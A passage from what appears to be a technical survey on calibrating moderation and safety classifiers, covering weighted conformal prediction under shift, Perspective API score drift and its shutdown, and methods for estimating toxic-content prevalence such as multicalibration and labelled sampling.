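After an alarm, Leong's system uses weighted conformal prediction, which is meant to restore 90% coverage. The weights come from a second classifier that distinguishes old texts from new ones using the safety classifier's embeddings. The system limits each weight to between 0.1 and 10.

The table shows coverage on the new texts with ordinary and with weighted prediction sets.

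| Classifier | Jailbreaks, ordinary | Jailbreaks, weighted | Paraphrases, ordinary | Paraphrases, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 82.5% | 98.5% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 79.0% | 81.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54.0% | 56.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 69.0% | 76.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

Weighting made a large difference only for DeBERTa. For the other three, the second classifier separated old and new texts perfectly. It gave every calibration text an almost zero probability of being new, so all 300 weights were at the lower limit of 0.1. Equal weights don't indicate which calibration texts resemble the new ones, so the method becomes ordinary conformal prediction.

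The failure is silent because the software still produces weights and a threshold. A common check, the effective sample size, even looks ideal:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = (300 × 0.1)² / (300 × 0.1²) = 300

A value near the number of calibration texts normally means that no few texts dominate. Here it means that the weighting does nothing.

The small gains that remain come partly from an implementation detail. Leong gives each new text a fixed weight of 1, so the total weight is 31 and the threshold must cover 27.9 of it. That takes 279 of the 300 calibration texts, or 93% instead of 90%. The original method gives the new text its own estimated weight, which would be 10 here, or a quarter of the total, so every set would contain both labels. This would have preserved coverage but left every text undecided. Leong's version still gave answers, but its coverage was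 far too low.

A classifier can usually separate any two groups of texts perfectly, even random ones, when each text is represented by more numbers than there are texts. Llama Guard represents each text with 4,096 numbers, and the second classifier had only a few hundred texts to separate. Leong checked this by randomly dividing unshifted texts into two groups. With Text-Moderation's 768 numbers, the second classifier reached 94% accuracy on its training texts, but its AUROC on held-out texts was 0.53, close to guessing. About 30% of the weights still fell to the lower limit, even though there was no shift. Leong didn't run this check for Llama Guard or ShieldGemma.

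The remedy was to compress the representations with principal component analysis before training the second classifier. This method keeps only the directions in which the texts vary most. With 32 dimensions, the second classifier could no longer separate the groups perfectly, and the weights differed again. On the jailbreak prompts, coverage rose by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard, to 88.5%, and by 20.5 points for ShieldGemma, to 89.5%. With 64 dimensions, ShieldGemma's weights no longer differed, and with 128 neither model's did. A site can't know in advance how many dimensions to keep, but it can check whether its weights are all at the limit.

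Leong didn't repeat the coverage measurement with 32 dimensions on the other shifts, including the paraphrases, which had caused the largest losses. The method also has no coverage guarantee, because it estimates and limits the weights and uses a fixed weight for the new text. The study doesn't report how many sets contained both labels. A higher threshold adds labels to the sets, so some of the recovered coverage may come from texts that now receive both labels, which leaves them undecided.

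A more basic problem is that the calibration set contained only harmless prompts, while all the new texts were labelled harmful. A threshold based on harmless prompts gives no guarantee for harmful ones, even when the wording stays the same, so unfamiliar text may not be the cause of the low coverage in this test. Weighting can't supply the missing class, so a site that wants to cover harmful texts has to include labelled examples of them in its calibration set.

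## Measurements of moderation tools in use

A classifier in daily use scores texts that nobody has labelled, so its users rarely learn how accurate its scores are. Perspective API, which Jigsaw launched in 2017, has the longest public record of these tools. It is free and covers 18 languages, and Jigsaw (2021) put its traffic at 500 million requests a day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used it to measure online discussions in 50 of these papers and to judge the output of language models in 61.

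Perspective shuts down on December 31, 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, AI has advanced and demand for a standalone toxicity tool has fallen. Jigsaw is not directly helping users move to another tool.

### What a Perspective score means

Perspective API's archived home page, *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, describes the score as the likelihood that someone will perceive a text as toxic. Talk, Coral's commenting tool for news sites, used a default threshold of "0.8 or 80%". The early website of Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, advised against automated moderation because the models made too many errors, and suggested using the scores to help moderators choose what to review.

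Jigsaw calibrates the scores to a reference dataset rather than to any site's own comments. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) report in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* that Jigsaw used isotonic regression. They understood the main purpose to be keeping 0.8 a useful threshold whenever Jigsaw updated the model. According to Hartmann and colleagues, half of the reference dataset is toxic.

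Few real collections of comments are half toxic. If a site's comments differed from the reference set only in prevalence, the prior correction from the section on distribution shift would give these probabilities:

| Perspective score | If 10% of comments are toxic | If 2.5% are toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

Field studies found gaps of about this size. In *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives*, only 50% of participants agreed with Perspective about content it had scored as 90% likely to be toxic. The close match with the table may be partly coincidence, because that study's content differed from the reference set in other ways.

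### Recalibration on election tweets

Vidgen and colleagues collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the 2017 British general election. They drew 50 tweets from each 0.05-wide band of Perspective's scores, for a total of 1,000, and drew another 1,000 in the same way for a hate speech classifier by Davidson and colleagues. Five annotators labelled each tweet, and the majority decided its final label.

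Spreading the sample evenly across the score bands gives enough high-scoring tweets to study, which a random sample might not. It preserves the relation between score and toxicity because the tweets within each band are still drawn at random. But it changes the overall share of toxic tweets, so the share in the sample is a poor estimate of the share among all 8.93 million.

Perspective's scores were far too high. The 1,000 sampled tweets were spread evenly across the score range, so their average score was about 0.5, but the strictest annotator labeled only 103 of them toxic and the most lenient labeled 12. At a score of 0.7, the estimated probability of toxicity was about 0.2. For the hate speech classifier, the estimated probability of hate did not exceed 0.4 at any score.

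The researchers corrected the scores with a smooth curve, fitted by a Bayesian method that also estimates the curve's uncertainty. Isotonic regression gave similar results. When they fitted the curve on 80% of the labelled tweets and tested it on the rest, the Brier score fell from 0.25 to 0.06. A Brier score of 0.25 on evenly spread scores implies that roughly a tenth of the tweets were toxic. Giving every tweet a score of 0.1 would then have given a Brier score of about 0.09, so most of the improvement came from lowering the scores. The rest came from Perspective's ranking of the tweets, which was already good (AUROC 0.90).

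Miscalibration mattered most for candidates who received few tweets. Ivan Lewis received 3,700, of which ten scored above 0.7 and two above 0.8, so the choice of threshold changed both the measured amount of abuse and when it seemed to occur. Adding up calibrated probabilities avoids the need for a threshold, since 50 tweets with a probability of 0.2 each count as ten toxic tweets in total. For Diane Abbott, who received 126,000 tweets, a threshold of 0.8 and the calibrated probabilities showed similar patterns over time.

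This correction is now only of historical interest and is specific to one version of Perspective, one election campaign and annotators who were all university-educated and aged 18 to 30.

### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, and users could not choose which version scored their texts. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) measured how retraining affected scores on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models continue them with toxic text. The collection's creators had published Perspective scores from 2020 or earlier, and Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts in February 2023.

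The number of openings scored above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% reduction, but its counts give 46%. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. The collection originally had 25,000 full sentences with scores of 0.75 or higher, and 5,228 remained.

The changes also affected published comparisons. HELM, a benchmark to which Stanford researchers keep adding models, had scored each model's output when the model was added. When HELM had been running for only about six months, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of them, which moved 24 models in the ranking. One OpenAI model went from 35th place to 23rd, although its text was the same.

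The lower scores may have been more accurate, but Pozzobon and colleagues collected no human labels to test this. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) had labelled social media comments from August 2021 and noticed a sharp drop in Perspective's scores in May 2022. They compared both versions' scores with the same labels and found that the newer scores were still too high but closer to the observed frequencies. An update can therefore improve calibration while making results from different years incomparable.

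Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring every text in a comparison with the same version of Perspective, which will be impossible once the service closes. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a fixed reference, but new comments can't be scored this way.

They find no available classifier with both a fixed version and a clear statement of what it measures. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's datasets and shares their definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service uses a model name that always points to the latest version, so its scores can also change without notice. For guard models such as Llama Guard, the definition depends on the instructions each user writes. On the support forum for Discourse, a program for running online forums, users losing access to Perspective are getting advice to switch to general language models,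 whose scores would need calibrating from scratch.

### From scores to prevalence

Researchers and regulators often want to know what share of a platform's comments are toxic rather than which ones. Averaging uncalibrated scores or counting flagged comments gives a biased estimate. Wu and Resnick describe a better, two-phase procedure.

In the calibration phase, researchers score a base dataset, label a sample of it and fit a calibration curve c(s), the share of comments with score s that are toxic. They use the curve and the scores of the whole base dataset to calculate the prevalence of toxic comments and the distribution of scores among toxic comments, g₁(s), and among harmless ones, g₀(s).

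In the extrapolation phase, researchers score a new dataset without labelling any of it. They know only f′(s), the share of new comments with each score, so they have to assume that something from the base dataset still holds. One option is to assume that the calibration curve is stable, which gives the new prevalence as

π′ = Σ f′(s) × c(s)

The other is to assume that the scores within each class are stable, as they are under label shift. The researchers then look for the π′ that comes closest to satisfying

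f′(s) = π′ × g₁(s) + (1 − π′) × g₀(s)

The answers can be far apart. The classifier in the label-shift example gave 200 of 1,000 comments a high score, and 40% of those were toxic, compared with 2.5% of the rest. It therefore gave high scores to 80% of toxic comments and 13.3% of harmless ones.

Suppose only 150 of the next month's 1,000 comments get a high score. With a stable curve, the prevalence is

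0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.025 = 8.1%

With stable scores within each class, the earlier formula for adjusting a count of flagged comments gives

(0.15 − 0.133) / (0.80 − 0.133) = 2.5%

The table repeats the calculation for other months.

| Share with a high score | Prevalence, stable curve | Prevalence, stable class scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3% | 0% (the formula gives −5%) |
| 15% | 8.1% | 2.5% |
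| 20% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 30% | 13.8% | 25.0% |

The method that assumes a stable curve dampens changes in the scores, and its estimate always stays between 2.5% and 40%. The method that assumes stable class scores amplifies the same changes, here by four times as much. The two methods would always agree if the classifier were perfect.

Moderators could label a few new comments to test whether the calibration curve or the distribution of scores within each class has stayed stable. In the month with 150 high-scoring comments, 60 of those are toxic if the curve is stable, but only 20 if the class distributions are. In a random sample of 50 of these comments, moderators would find about 20 toxic ones in the first case and about 7 in the second.

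Wu and Resnick tested both assumptions on simulated data, with 20,000 items in each dataset and labels for up to 2,000 items in the base dataset.

| What stayed stable | Classifier | True prevalence | Estimate, stable curve | Estimate, stable class scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class scores | Strong | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Class scores | Weak | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Curve | Strong | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
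| Curve | Weak | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

The right assumption gave a good estimate even with the weak classifier. Under the wrong assumption, the estimate was off by 3 to 7 percentage points with the strong classifier and by 36 to 65 with the weak one.

For toxicity, Wu and Resnick lean towards assuming a stable curve, since covariate shift fits moderation better than label shift. But they point out that covariate shift alone doesn't keep the curve stable, as in the earlier example where insults and sarcastic remarks all scored 0.8.

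### Toxic comments on three platforms

Wu and Resnick then estimated the weekly share of toxic comments about news on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube in 2022. For each news story, they took the same number of comments from each platform, so that a platform wouldn't look more toxic just because its users discussed divisive stories more. They had five crowd workers label each of about 1,150 comments per platform, all posted in August 2021.

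An estimated 12.9% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter and 7.8% on Reddit. Averaging Perspective's raw scores would have given much higher figures for all three. The calibration curves differed by platform, so a comment scored 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on Twitter or Reddit.

The choice of assumption affected the estimates far more than sampling error did. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter was estimated to be more toxic than Reddit if the calibration curve was assumed to be stable, but less toxic if the class scores were assumed to be stable.

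Jigsaw's update to its model in May 2022 provided an unplanned test, since toxicity on all three platforms is unlikely to have dropped that same week. Wu and Resnick fitted a new curve by running their old labelled comments through the new version. The estimates based on a stable curve then hardly moved, while those based on stable class scores fell sharply. Wu and Resnick take this as a reason to prefer the stable curve.

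The steady estimates are only weak evidence that the curve is stable, because assuming a stable curve produces steady estimates even when the assumption is wrong. If Perspective had scored comments at random, the curve would have been flat and every week's estimate would have equalled the prevalence in August 2021. The sharp fall is better evidence against the other assumption, which, if true, should also have given similar estimates with both versions.

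The case study shows that keeping a labelled sample is worthwhile, because a site can rescore it and recalibrate within hours when a supplier changes a model without notice. The site can't use the sample to tell whether commenters or readers have changed since it was labelled. By the last weeks of 2022, the labels were more than a year old.

### Multicalibration

The calibration curve moves because comments with the same score can be of different kinds. Multicalibration addresses this by requiring the scores to be right within each kind. For every score p and every group g in a chosen collection,

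E[Y − s(X) | s(X) = p, X in g] = 0

where Y is 1 for a toxic comment and s(X) is the score. Groups can overlap, and they can be based on any feature of a comment, such as its language, topic or length. The corrections for comments that mention social groups, in the section on groups and annotators, are one use of this idea.

In practice the condition can hold only approximately. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) requires the average squared calibration error in each group to be below α divided by the group's share of the data, so the guarantee is weaker for smaller groups. With α = 0.0001, scores can be off by about 0.014 in a group with half the comments and by 0.1 in a group with 1% of them.

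A more general version replaces groups with functions h(X) that give each comment a weight:

E[(Y − s(X)) × h(X) | s(X) = p] = 0

This version explains why multicalibration is enough under covariate shift. Let w(X) be the density ratio, which says how much more common a text is on the new site than in the old data. Because the chance that a given text is toxic stays the same,

new prevalence − average score on the new site = E[w(X) × (Y − s(X))]

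where the right-hand side is an average over the old data. If w is one of the functions h, or a weighted sum of them, this average is zero. The average score then equals the new prevalence. Ordinary calibration guarantees this only if w depends on nothing but the score.

In the example of insults and sarcastic remarks, the score of 0.8 was too high on the new site, where 90% of these comments were sarcastic. A classifier that is multicalibrated for sarcasm scores the insults 1.0 and the sarcastic remarks 0.6. Its average on the new site is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, which is correct.

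The site never has to calculate w, which is a big advantage with text, where density ratios are hard to estimate. One classifier can also serve many new sites. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) includes a theorem on this kind of transfer and cites earlier experiments in which multicalibrated models did as well as reweighting, and often better.

Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, apply the result to prevalence estimation. They show that the usual correction for a classifier's error rates fails under covariate shift because those rates differ between populations. In a simulation, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while a multicalibrated estimator's bias stayed near zero. They also estimated employment in different US states from census survey data and used a language model to classify political texts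 from four countries. Multicalibration substantially reduced the bias in both cases.

Neither application involves toxicity detection, where the conditions are harder to meet. Employment probably depends on a few recorded features, such as age and education, while the features that make a comment toxic can be as subtle as irony. Linder and colleagues stress that the calibration data should cover the main features that may differ in new populations. If the calibration data contain no examples of a new slang word, no group can be used to correct the scores of comments that contain it.

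The guarantee also fails when the chance that a given text is toxic changes. This happens under concept shift, as when a forum bans a phrase it used to allow. It can also happen under label shift, as when abusive users leave a site. An ambiguous remark is then more likely to be a joke, but a multicalibrated classifier gives it the same score as before.

Sites also need a way to find the groups. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a method that requires only a list of features. It trains decision trees to predict the remaining errors in the scores, corrects the scores and repeats. It stops early because too many rounds would fit chance patterns in the calibration data.

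### Measuring with fresh labels

Platforms can avoid most of these assumptions by labelling new content every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that does this, using a classifier only to choose what to label. In a simplified version, a site has 500 high-scoring comments and 9,500 low-scoring ones, and labels 100 of each. If 40 of the first hundred and one of the second are toxic, the estimated prevalence is

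(500 × 0.40 + 9,500 × 0.01) / 10,000 = 2.95%

A bad classifier makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the sampling rates are known. Here the estimate is imprecise because almost a third of it comes from the one toxic comment with a low score.

A language model provides the labels because human labelling would be too slow and expensive. The model's errors matter a great deal when violations are rare. If 3% of comments are toxic and the model catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it will flag about 4.6% of all comments as toxic. The system can correct for these errors with a set of expert-labelled examples, but this again assumes that the model's error rates are the same on those examples as on today's comments.

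*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes a cheaper system for experiments in which a platform shows two versions of a feature to different users. A calibrated classifier estimates the prevalence of violating content in both groups every day, with no new labels. In one experiment, the estimate averaged 0.16 percentage points lower in the treated group, from a baseline of about 3.8%. A single measurement with language-model labels was too imprecise to detect such a small difference.

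The evidence for the difference is a sign test on the daily results, with a p-value below 0.001. The test treats the days as independent, so about ten days in a row with the same sign would be enough for that p-value. If the same users stay in each group, a chance difference between the groups would recur every day and make the p-value too small. The researchers also ran the test on an experiment where they expected no effect, which helps guard against this problem. A feature that changes what people write could also change the calibration curve in only one group, which would appear in the classifier's results as a change in prevalence.

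No benchmark could have revealed an effect of this size on real users, or the drop in Perspective's scores in May 2022. But field data usually leave out the comments that moderation has already removed. Wu and Resnick excluded deleted and moderated comments on Reddit, so their figures describe what readers still see, not what moderators have to deal with.

Fresh human judgements are the scarcest part of these measurements, but a site doesn't need many to check its most important threshold. If it removes comments scored above 0.8 and moderators relabel a random 200 of them without seeing the scores, the site can estimate the share that are toxic to within about 7 percentage points. Finding missed abuse takes a second sample from the comments left up. None of these field studies measured the coverage of conformal prediction sets, but a site that uses them could measure it with the same labels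 if it adjusts for how likely each comment was to be sampled.
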